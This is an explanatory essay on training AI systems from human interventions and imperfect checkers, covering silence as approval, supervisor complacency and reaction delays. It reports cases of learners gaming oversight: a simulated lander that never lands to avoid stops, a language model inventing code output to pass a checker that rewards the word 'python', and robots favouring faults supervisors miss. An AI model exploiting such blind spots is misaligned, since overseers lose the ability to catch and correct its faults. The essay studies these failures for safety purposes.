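The learner sees that the supervisor intervened over scratches in 3 percent of runs. If there are no false alarms, that number is the fault rate multiplied by the detection rate. The robot might scratch plates in 3 percent of runs under a supervisor who always notices, in 30 percent under one who notices a tenth of the time, or in every run under one who notices 3 percent of the time. More runs would make the 3 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of these is true.

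Statisticians call this an identification problem. Because the detection rate can't exceed 100 percent, the log shows that scratches occur in at least 3 percent of runs and spills in at least 9 percent. But either could occur in up to 100 percent of runs, so the log doesn't establish which is more common.

The same problem appears in positive-unlabelled learning, where some positive cases are labelled and the rest are mixed in with the negatives, unlabelled. In supervision, faults are the positives, interventions are the labels, and silence is the absence of a label. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, calls the probability that a positive case with given attributes gets a label the "propensity score", which here is the detection rate for a given kind of fault. Researchers can train a classifier without bias if they know how cases come to be labelled,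 but otherwise they need further assumptions.

The simplest assumption is that misses are uniform, meaning every positive case is equally likely to be labeled. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) argue in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most data of this kind violate it, because people tend to label cases that are easy to obtain or obviously positive. The survey gives the example of a sick person whose chance of visiting a doctor depends on social position and how severe the symptoms are. Medical records therefore undercount mild illness for much the same reason that the robot's log undercounts scratches.

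In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that tries to work out what a person wants by watching her. They split her behaviour into what she wants (her reward function) and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and lapses. The learner observes only the behaviour, and they prove that every reward function fits this behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

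Three of the possible explanations are especially simple:

- she wants nothing in particular and would behave this way regardless;
- she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does;
- she is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of what she does.

Treating silence as approval is much like assuming that the supervisor is perfectly rational. If she lets a scratch on a plate pass, the learner concludes that she doesn't mind scratches. Most people would accept a different explanation, that she dislikes scratches but can't see the undersides of plates. That explanation requires a more complicated planner, the model of how her preferences lead to her actions.

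More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows exactly how she behaves in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program for it, and show that the three crude explanations are among the simplest available. They also show that any sensible explanation has a counterpart, with the opposite wants and the opposite planner, that is about equally simple. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what she is likely to want or what counts as a lapse, which observation alone can't supply.

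The theorem allows for any planner, but a robot's supervisor is much easier to model. A few detection rates largely describe her lapses, and an engineer can measure them by planting known faults. But someone first has to decide that the planted events are faults. If the engineer shows her the scratched plates afterwards and asks her, he is assuming that her judgement when she inspects a plate counts for more than her silence at the time. Most people would readily accept that assumption, but it doesn't come from the log of interventions.

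### Policies that avoid every intervention

A supervisor who catches every fault she looks for can still leave the learner with many policies to choose from. The simulated spacecraft that avoided interventions by never landing comes from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), first released as *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*. In their set-up, pressing the stop button ends the run, and φ(s, a) is again the probability of an intervention.

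They describe each policy by v(s, a), the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each situation, with earlier steps counting for more. Its average rate of interventions is

Σ v(s, a) × φ(s, a)

summed over all situations and actions. The possible values of v form a many-sided shape with flat faces, like a cut gem in many dimensions. Because the sum is linear, the policies with the fewest interventions make up one face of that shape. The face may be a single corner, in which case avoiding interventions determines exactly how the learner should behave. It may also be an edge or a whole side, and then the interventions give no reason to prefer one point on it to another.

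If some policy draws no interventions, a simpler way to find that face is to rule out every action the supervisor might stop, then every action that could lead to a situation where all the available actions are ruled out. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions draws no interventions. For example, if a spacecraft's supervisor objects only when the craft descends too fast near the ground, the craft can still hover, drift away or land gently.

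The gap in true reward between the best and worst policies that survive measures how informative the interventions are. If the gap is small, the learner can pick any survivor without losing much reward. A supervisor who objects only to fast descents is uninformative, even if she never misses one, because landing and hovering both survive and landing is worth far more. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the survivors is right for every task. Whichever policy the rule picks, a different survivor takes some action in some situation more or less often, and the rule's choice is worse on a task that rewards or penalises exactly that action, respectively.

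RIFT uses its prior policy to choose among the remaining options, with a weight ω on staying close to that policy. Pronovost and colleagues prove that for any ω above zero, RIFT draws fewer interventions than the prior policy did, unless that policy already drew the fewest possible. As ω shrinks toward zero, RIFT approaches whichever minimum-intervention policy is closest to the prior. In effect, the learner rules out the forbidden actions and then earns a reward of log π₀(a | s) for each remaining one, where π₀(a | s) is the probability that the prior policy would have chosen it. It also earns a bonus for varied behaviour. If the prior policy would descend gently with probability 0.6 and hover with probability 0.05, these actions earn about −0.5 and −3.0, so the learner is more likely to descend.

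To test this, Pronovost and colleagues trained an expert policy for a standard lunar-landing simulation and used it in place of a human supervisor. The expert stopped the learner whenever the learner's action was worse than its own by more than a set margin. They also trained prior policies to imitate the expert's demonstrations, including one that landed successfully about half the time. RIFT succeeded more often than RLIF at every margin they tried, and its advantage was largest when the margin was widest.

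They then replaced the expert's judgement with simple rules. RIFT sometimes crashed into the ground when the rules covered only horizontal movement. When a rule was so strict that it forbade the expert's own descents, RIFT learned to descend more slowly than in any demonstration and to circle back if its first attempt failed. In a different simulation, of a running animal, RLIF avoided interventions by bouncing up and down while creeping forward, whereas RIFT ran faster.

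When Pronovost and colleagues used a prior policy that had itself learned only from interventions, RIFT did no better than RLIF. That policy also landed about half the time, but it added nothing beyond what the interventions already conveyed. RIFT did worse with a random prior policy than with none. They also found that the learner still learned to avoid being stopped when they set the penalty to zero but had it treat each stop as final, with no later reward available. Its success rate collapsed.

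The current version of the paper adds tests with a less reliable supervisor. In one set, the supervisor misses a given share of the steps where it should have intervened, and in another it reacts late. The table gives selected success rates with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No misses | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 80% of steps missed | 0.31 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
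| 95% of steps missed | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| 99% of steps missed | 0.20 ± 0.19 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| No delay | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 8 steps late | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 20 steps late | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 32 steps late | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |

RLIF clearly did worse when 99 percent of steps were missed than when none were, but the intervals are too wide to show where the decline began. Its success was higher at 95 percent than at 80 percent, probably by chance. A delay of 32 steps left it almost unable to land. A late stop penalises whatever the learner is doing when the supervisor reacts, which may have little to do with the fault.

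RIFT tolerated missed interventions, as expected when the misses are uniform. Missing 99 percent of steps at random shrinks the average penalty to a hundredth, which has the same effect as raising ω a hundredfold. In separate tests, success stayed near its best when ω varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. Uniform misses shouldn't change which policy is best for RLIF, so its performance probably declined because a much weaker signal is harder to learn from in a limited number of steps. False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed interventions did. When 99 percent of otherwise faultless runs contained a false alarm, its success fell to 0.61 ± 0.17, because each one ended the run and hid what would have followed.

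These results are weak evidence about distracted people. The tests involved no human supervisors, and the misses were random, uniform and independent of each other. Under those conditions, a supervisor who misses 99 percent of steps still has 50 chances to notice a fault that lasts 50 steps, and will stop it about 40 percent of the time. A person reading a message on her phone would miss all 50 steps. The tests also didn't include a fault like the hidden scratches, which the supervisor misses far more often than other faults.

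### Does noise average out?

Missed faults average out as noise in a large dataset only if the supervisor gets a fresh chance to catch the fault each time.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one of the robot's habits is a fault, and the supervisor has watched it 20 times without intervening. If she has an independent 15 percent chance of catching a fault each time she sees it, the probability that the habit is a fault falls to about 0.2 percent, so repeated silence is informative even when the supervisor misses most faults. But her 15 percent detection rate may instead mean that she always catches 15 percent of the kinds of fault and never catches the rest. In that case the first silence lowers the probability to 4.3 percent, and the next 19 provide no further evidence.

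The best support for the reply comes from language models that learn to solve mathematical or programming problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker rewards each answer it accepts. Accepting a wrong answer is like a supervisor missing a fault, and rejecting a correct answer is like a supervisor raising a false alarm. The comparison is imperfect because the checker judges every answer and is never silent.

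Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how random checking errors affect this kind of training. In their model, the share p of wrong answers to a given problem changes over time as

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. J is the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. For a supervisor, this is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing improves on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments with Python programming, training switched from improvement to decline at about J = 0, as predicted.

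By this analysis, a supervisor who catches 15 percent of errors and raises no false alarms is good enough. The learner would reach the same final result as with a perfect supervisor, provided that it sometimes behaves well to begin with and trains for long enough. When no correct answer is ever rejected, the time needed to reach a given low error rate is proportional to 1/√J in the later stages of training, so with J = 0.15 the learner would take about 2.6 times as long.

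Real training has a limited budget, so a delay can lower the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the final score in Rad and colleagues' experiments was 20.8 with no errors. When J was 0.3, the score was 16.0 if most errors were rejections of good answers and 14.6 if most were acceptances of bad ones, so missed faults did somewhat more harm than false alarms. The survey also describes a model that collapsed when 30 percent of its rewards were flipped at random, although J was still well above zero.

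Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance of errors. They trained a model on short programming problems and, with a fixed probability for each problem, reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts. At error rates up to 20 percent, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the score without errors, and at 30 percent it was about two points lower, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Reversing the results of individual attempts was more harmful at the one error rate where they compared the two methods.

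The paper's controlled experiments drew fresh errors each time a problem came up and, as the paper notes, "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". When a language model judged the programs instead of tests, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a large judge and to 0.704 with a small one. These were single runs, and the judges differed in overall accuracy as well as in the kinds of mistakes they made.

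In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested blind spots directly by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a deliberately flawed checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers at random, training mostly took longer. When it always accepted answers that were close to correct, the model soon gave answers that nearly always passed, and it stopped improving. A checker that accepted anything containing the word "Certainly" also kept the model from reaching its potential.

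The worst defect was accepting any answer that contained the word "python". The model began writing code and making up its output, and Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct answers fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse completely even if the checker wrongly accepts very few answers at the start. The learner produces more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts, so the checker's error rate rises during training. The supervisor's overall detection rate worsened in the same way when the dishwasher robot tightened its grip. More training data would make this worse, since the learner would have more chances to find the blind spot.

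Some blind spots do not have this effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete program tests inflated the training score by about 8 points but left performance on new problems essentially unchanged. They also report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the damage depended on how often the model initially came across the defect, multiplied by the extra reward it then received. The model did not exploit a defect that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small. The hidden scratches are more dangerous. They already occur in 30 percent of runs and go unnoticed 90 percent of the time, so a grip that causes fewer spills but more scratches would reliably draw fewer interventions.

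## Why do supervisors miss behaviour they would object to?

Suppose the dishwasher robot leaves a bowl facing up after fifty minutes, and its supervisor doesn't correct it. She may have lost concentration because little had happened in that time. She may have turned to her email because the robot had loaded the last forty plates without trouble. Or she may have seen the bowl but not known that it would fill with dirty water.

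Psychologists call the loss of concentration over a long watch the vigilance decrement. The supervisor's turning to email is an example of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. The misunderstanding about the bowl comes from a lack of knowledge. A break would restore her concentration, and a broken glass would probably make her put the email away, but she still wouldn't know about the bowls.

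### Concentration over a long watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) drew on earlier vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to detect rare abnormalities, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators log readings was a traditional way to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

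If this limit applies to the dishwasher session, silence in the second half hour is weaker evidence of approval than silence in the first. EIL, Sirius and RLIF treat the two alike. This does limited harm if every kind of fault is equally likely at any time, because the supervisor then misses about the same share of each kind. But robots often work in a fixed order. If the robot always loads plates in the first half hour and glasses in the second, and the supervisor catches 80 percent of faults in the first half hour and 40 percent in the second, faults with glasses will draw half as many interventions as equally common faults with plates.

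Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention applies to displays on which almost nothing happens. A supervisor watching a moving robot has more to look at, so her attention may last longer.

### Trust in a system that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a desktop flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the software missed. For some people, the software detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose software detected a constant share were substantially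 worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

Both groups had been watching for the same length of time, so fading concentration alone can't explain the difference. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. Complacency seems to arise when people have other work and shift their attention away from the part that seems to work without supervision. Many people who supervise AI systems have other work, since the system is often there to free them for it.

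Practice doesn't eliminate complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in experts as well as novices. They also found that both groups show automation bias, the related tendency to follow a decision aid when it is wrong. This bias affects teams too, and training and instructions don't prevent it.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a well-documented case of a supervisor staying silent while not paying attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. An Uber test car was driving itself at night with one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.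 The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time.

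The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and unfamiliarity with the system as factors. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance a few months before. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also faulted Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators.

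Complacency probably played a part even if the operator knowingly broke a rule by streaming a show on duty. The NTSB described her 26.5-second glance as deliberate, but she would probably not have taken that risk in a car she expected to fail. The car's log would look the same whatever her motive.

The NTSB's report is about safety and doesn't suggest that Uber trained its software on operators' silence. If a method like Sirius had used the log, it would have dropped the last two seconds or so before the operator steered. It would have kept, as behaviour to imitate, about 3.6 seconds in which the car drove toward a pedestrian it had already detected, and everything the car did during the 26.5-second glance.

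### Faults that the supervisor can't recognise

Bainbridge argued that automation gradually removes the knowledge a supervisor needs. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be an inexperienced operator by the time he has to take over. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They gain this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge noted a concern that these plants were relying on skills later generations of operators would not have. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

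Bainbridge also described a difficulty that training can't remove. Engineers may automate a decision because human judgement isn't good enough for it. The person monitoring the computer then has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept, which she called "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

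Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. They argue that supervising such agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires, and that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire those abilities. They add that training on the resulting careless approvals could make matters worse. Some might object that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and track as they happen. Much of their evidence on agents is users' own reports of declining skill and attention, so it doesn't establish how fast the decline is.

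Even a skilled supervisor may lack information that the learner has. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) analyses this case as a game between a person who knows what she wants and an AI system that has information about whether its proposed action is safe. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the movement will probably topple the stack. The operator can't see the damage from the floor.

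She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the proposal is hazardous. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her on average, and a hazardous one −840. Her expected value is therefore

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 301 − 252 = +49

This is better than the zero she would get by stopping the robot, so she lets it go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34 percent. The robot could ask her to review the action, which would lower the result by 100. But if she doesn't take the question as a sign of danger, she will still say yes, so the robot doesn't ask. The expected result is −840.

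The operator was attentive and her arithmetic was right. Her silence shows that the risk looked worth taking given what she knew, but a learner that treated her silence as approval of the outcome would infer that she doesn't mind a toppled stack. In this model she can't override the robot unless it asks, and Tong notes that a learner then can't infer anything about her preferences from her willingness to trust the robot.

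Tong shows that the robot and operator can avoid the harm if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. This assumes that the robot recognises the danger and shares the operator's interests. If the robot hasn't noticed the bracket either, it has no reason to ask.

Operators who don't know that a behaviour is a problem will keep letting it pass, so their repeated silence adds no evidence of approval unless they learn from the consequences. In Tong's example, she would soon become suspicious of hazardous retrievals, because nine out of ten end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, but scratches on the undersides of plates would not alert her.

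### How programmers missed hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch a coding agent's mistakes when they have time to look for them. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each used an agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up what members owe after charges and refunds. The researchers controlled the quality of the agent's first attempt:

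- in two tasks the code was correct;
- in two it contained an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and display a comment explaining the problem;
- in two it contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks didn't catch.

The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied. Moving on meant deliberately accepting the code, so it should be better evidence of approval than silence.

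In the 71 tasks with silent defects and usable results, participants fixed 28 of the defects and left 43 in the code. In 34 of those 43 cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did in each task:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
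|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it successfully | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Participants skipped further checking in only six tasks, so inattention explains few of the failures. Most of the other failures came from checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider how refunds might go wrong.

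The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose with experience, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced programmers, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. People who often used AI agents did neither better nor worse than others. This supports neither Mitchell and colleagues' claim that using agents erodes the ability to supervise them nor the objection that users adapt, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

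Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. Only one of 12 participants fixed a function for merging overlapping class times, which took an average of 8.7 minutes, while nine of 12 fixed the billing function, which took 6.1. Because results varied so much between tasks, the overall rate of 39 percent depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

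The order of the tasks may have mattered as well. When a silent defect came straight after an obvious one, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. If the effect is real, a visible failure made people more careful, and a single success undid that. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 tasks came from just six people, who all did the tasks in the same order, and a few unusually trusting people among them could have produced much of the gap. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after an obvious failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

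After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 28 percent of silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but more of their checks were relevant to the task, and they interpreted the results better. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

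Programmers at work might do better or worse than the participants did. Four of the agent's six first attempts were defective, so participants had more reason for suspicion than most users of a good agent. Real projects are also much larger than a single function, which makes them harder to check thoroughly. But nothing depended on the code in the study, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason.

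### Why reliability makes silence less informative

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One said they checked an AI system's work at first and later let it run: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. The NTSB, summarising earlier research, likewise reports that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

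The detection rate therefore tends to fall as the learner improves. In an invented example, a tenth of the learner's actions early in training are faults, and the supervisor catches 90 percent of them. Later, only one action in a hundred is a fault, but she has relaxed and catches just 10 percent of them.

| Per 1,000 actions, with no false alarms | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 10 |
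| Interventions | 90 | 1 |
| Missed faults | 10 | 9 |
| Chance that any action is a fault | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that an uncorrected action is a fault | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Uncorrected actions are about equally safe in both periods, but for different reasons. Early on, the supervisor's silence lowers the estimated chance of a fault by a factor of nine. Later, it hardly changes the estimate, and nearly all the confidence that an action is safe comes from the learner's own record. Faults fall by 90 percent between the two periods, but almost as many go uncorrected as before. Interventions fall by 99 percent, so a learner that measures its progress by counting them will overestimate its improvement.

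A supervisor can miss behaviour she would object to without doing anything wrong, because checking takes time and is only worthwhile if it is likely enough to find something. Suppose a programmer takes five minutes to carefully review each function an agent writes. Her reviews catch 80 percent of defects, and each defect she misses takes two hours of her time later. If 10 percent of the functions are defective, a review saves her 9.6 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If 2 percent are defective, it saves about 1.9 minutes, which is less than the review takes. Reviewing stops being worthwhile once the defect rate falls below about 5 percent. If a missed defect would take up a 40-hour week, reviewing is worthwhile until the rate falls below about 0.3 percent.

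The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described this kind of reasoning. They checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the system do well. Some chose to stop checking, while others noticed they had stopped only after something went wrong.

Missed failures alone don't prove complacency, since someone who divides her attention sensibly among several tasks will miss some too. To show that a person checked too little, researchers need a standard for how much she should have checked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes one for a flight simulation in which software handles one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation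 monitored less efficiently than they could have by this standard. But they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

The same model only partly supports the idea that people should check reliable systems less, because its best strategy did not change with the automation's reliability. That result depends on how the model assigns penalties. In the programmer's case, reviews clearly become less valuable as defects become rarer.

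But she considers only her own time, not what the agent might learn from her silence. Once she has stopped reviewing, her silence carries no information, even if she had good reason to stop.

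## What goes wrong when there is too little time to react?

Even a supervisor who is watching closely and recognises a fault at once needs time to stop it. Suppose the dishwasher robot starts dragging a plate along the metal edge of the rack. The supervisor has to notice the scraping, decide whether the robot will correct itself, and reach the controls. Her reaction delay runs from the start of the scraping to her takeover, and the robot keeps choosing actions throughout.

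### How long people take

Most measurements come from experiments in which drivers take over from automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide the process into perceiving a signal, processing it, choosing a response, moving the hands and feet into position, and steering or braking. They combined 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mainly shows that people respond more slowly when they have more time. In urgent situations the mean was 2.25 seconds.

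Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, while looking at something without holding it added 0.29. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Many of these experiments had people take over repeatedly, so a supervisor who hasn't intervened for an hour may be slower than the results suggest.

Averages also hide the slowest reactions. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times usually have a long tail, with some drivers needing much more time than the average. In one experiment it lists, the median was 3.5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. Results from real cars can differ from those from simulators. Across 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, the average for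 each manufacturer was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

These figures measure the time until a driver first deliberately moves the wheel or pedals, and getting the car under control takes longer. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warning time was on average 6 seconds longer than the takeover time.

A robot's supervisor differs from these drivers in two ways. She is supposed to be watching already, which should make her faster than the many drivers who were reading or using a phone. But in 486 of Zhang and colleagues' 520 averages, the car asked the driver to take over, and timing started at that request. The supervisor gets no such alert when a robot starts to scrape a plate. If the fault develops gradually, noticing it may take longer than the rest of her response.

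### What the delay does to the training data

Suppose the robot chooses 10 actions a second and the supervisor takes control 1.5 seconds after a fault begins. The log then contains 15 uncorrected faulty actions. A training procedure that treats every uncorrected action as approved will wrongly label all 15 as approved, although they are the reason she stepped in. At the average takeover time from the driving studies, the log would contain 27 such actions.

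The errors made before the supervisor can react are a small share of the 34,800 uncorrected choices in the log, but they matter because they all fall in the same few situations. If the robot grips a wine glass too hard on ten occasions and she stops it after 1.5 seconds each time, the log holds 150 "approved" examples of gripping a glass too hard and possibly none of gripping one gently. A learner that imitates uncorrected actions would copy the hard grip unless her corrections outweighed those examples.

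Delay causes a different error when the fault ends before the supervisor can react. If the plate scrapes for half a second, she may dislike it, but there is nothing left to stop. The log records her silence, and there is no later takeover to link to the scrape.

How often this happens depends on how long the fault lasts. If her delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds, she will reach the controls in time for about 74 percent of faults that last 3 seconds, 21 percent of those that last 1 second and 8 percent of those that last half a second. Short faults therefore go uncorrected more often, however serious they are. A stalled robot, by contrast, stays stalled until someone helps it, which may be one reason people so often step in when progress stalls.

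The problem gets worse when the robot moves faster. If it drags the plate for 3 seconds, the supervisor usually stops it. If it makes the same movement three times as fast, the scrape lasts 1 second and she usually doesn't, so training that penalises takeovers will favour the faster scrape.

HG-DAgger discards data from periods when the supervisor is silent. This avoids false approvals, but delay still harms training because late corrections show only how to get out of trouble. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* measured this effect with a simulated humanoid and a simulated supervisor, using the same amount of correction data each time. HG-DAgger's reward was about 4,165 when the supervisor reacted quickly, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one.

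### Marking a window before each takeover

The simplest fix is to stop treating the last moments before a takeover as approved. EIL marks them as bad and Sirius leaves them out, so both need a rule for how long before the takeover those moments begin.

With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a one-second window would leave 5 faulty actions approved at each takeover. A three-second window would catch all 15, but it would also mark 15 harmless actions as faulty. These might be the careful approach to the glass before every crushing grip, in which case the robot could learn to stay away from glasses. Delays also vary between takeovers, so a window that suits one will be wrong for another.

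Spencer and colleagues submitted EIL to a robotics conference in 2020, and the reviews are public. One reviewer asked what would happen if a poorly chosen window mislabelled part of the data, and whether the window could adapt to the supervisor's habits. Another doubted that the window would suit every supervisor and pointed out that people can't stay constantly attentive when one or two seconds matter. In the later journal version, Spencer and colleagues claimed that a poor choice only brings EIL back toward HG-DAgger. They also suggested that a statistical method might infer a suitable window for less skilled supervisors, but they didn't test one.

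Later results suggest that the claim was too optimistic. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested EIL on data from a person supervising a simulated car, who was sometimes unintentionally late. At times the person failed to react, waited to see whether the car would recover, or took control too late to prevent a crash. The researchers tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Approving everything outside the shorter window worked poorly. Condemning everything inside the longer window also worked poorly, probably because it contained both good and bad actions. The researchers eventually approved only the actions outside the 30-step window.

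On a busy four-lane highway, every run of the EIL policy ended early because the car crashed or left the road, compared with 85 percent of runs with HG-DAgger. The EIL car covered about 130 units of distance on average, and the HG-DAgger car covered 510. EIL also drove fastest, which fits the paper's explanation that late takeovers cause the method to overestimate how good risky driving is. The two methods performed about equally well at a roundabout and an intersection. A badly chosen window is therefore sometimes, but not always, worse than ignoring silence altogether.

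### Spreading the blame over likely delays

A less abrupt approach is to divide the blame among earlier actions according to how likely the trainer is to have taken that long to respond to each. Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) describes a system that does this, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person praises or criticises the learner as it acts, and the learner tries to predict this feedback and chooses the action with the best prediction. Knox and Stone found that a trainer can judge individual actions if they are several seconds apart, but not if the learner takes several a second.

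TAMER therefore starts from a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the inspiration was research on how long people take to respond in visual search tasks. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, write the weight of an action as

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = F − E to t = F − S

where S and E are the times when the action started and ended, F is the time of the feedback, and f is the probability density of the delay. In words, w is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action.

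Suppose that 20 percent of a supervisor's reactions take 0.5 to 1 second, 50 percent take 1 to 2 seconds, and 30 percent take 2 to 4 seconds. At 10 actions a second, these ranges contain 5, 10 and 20 actions. If she objects now, each action in the first range gets 4 percent of the blame, each in the second gets 5 percent, and each in the third gets 1.5 percent. Actions in the last half second get none, because she couldn't have reacted to them yet.

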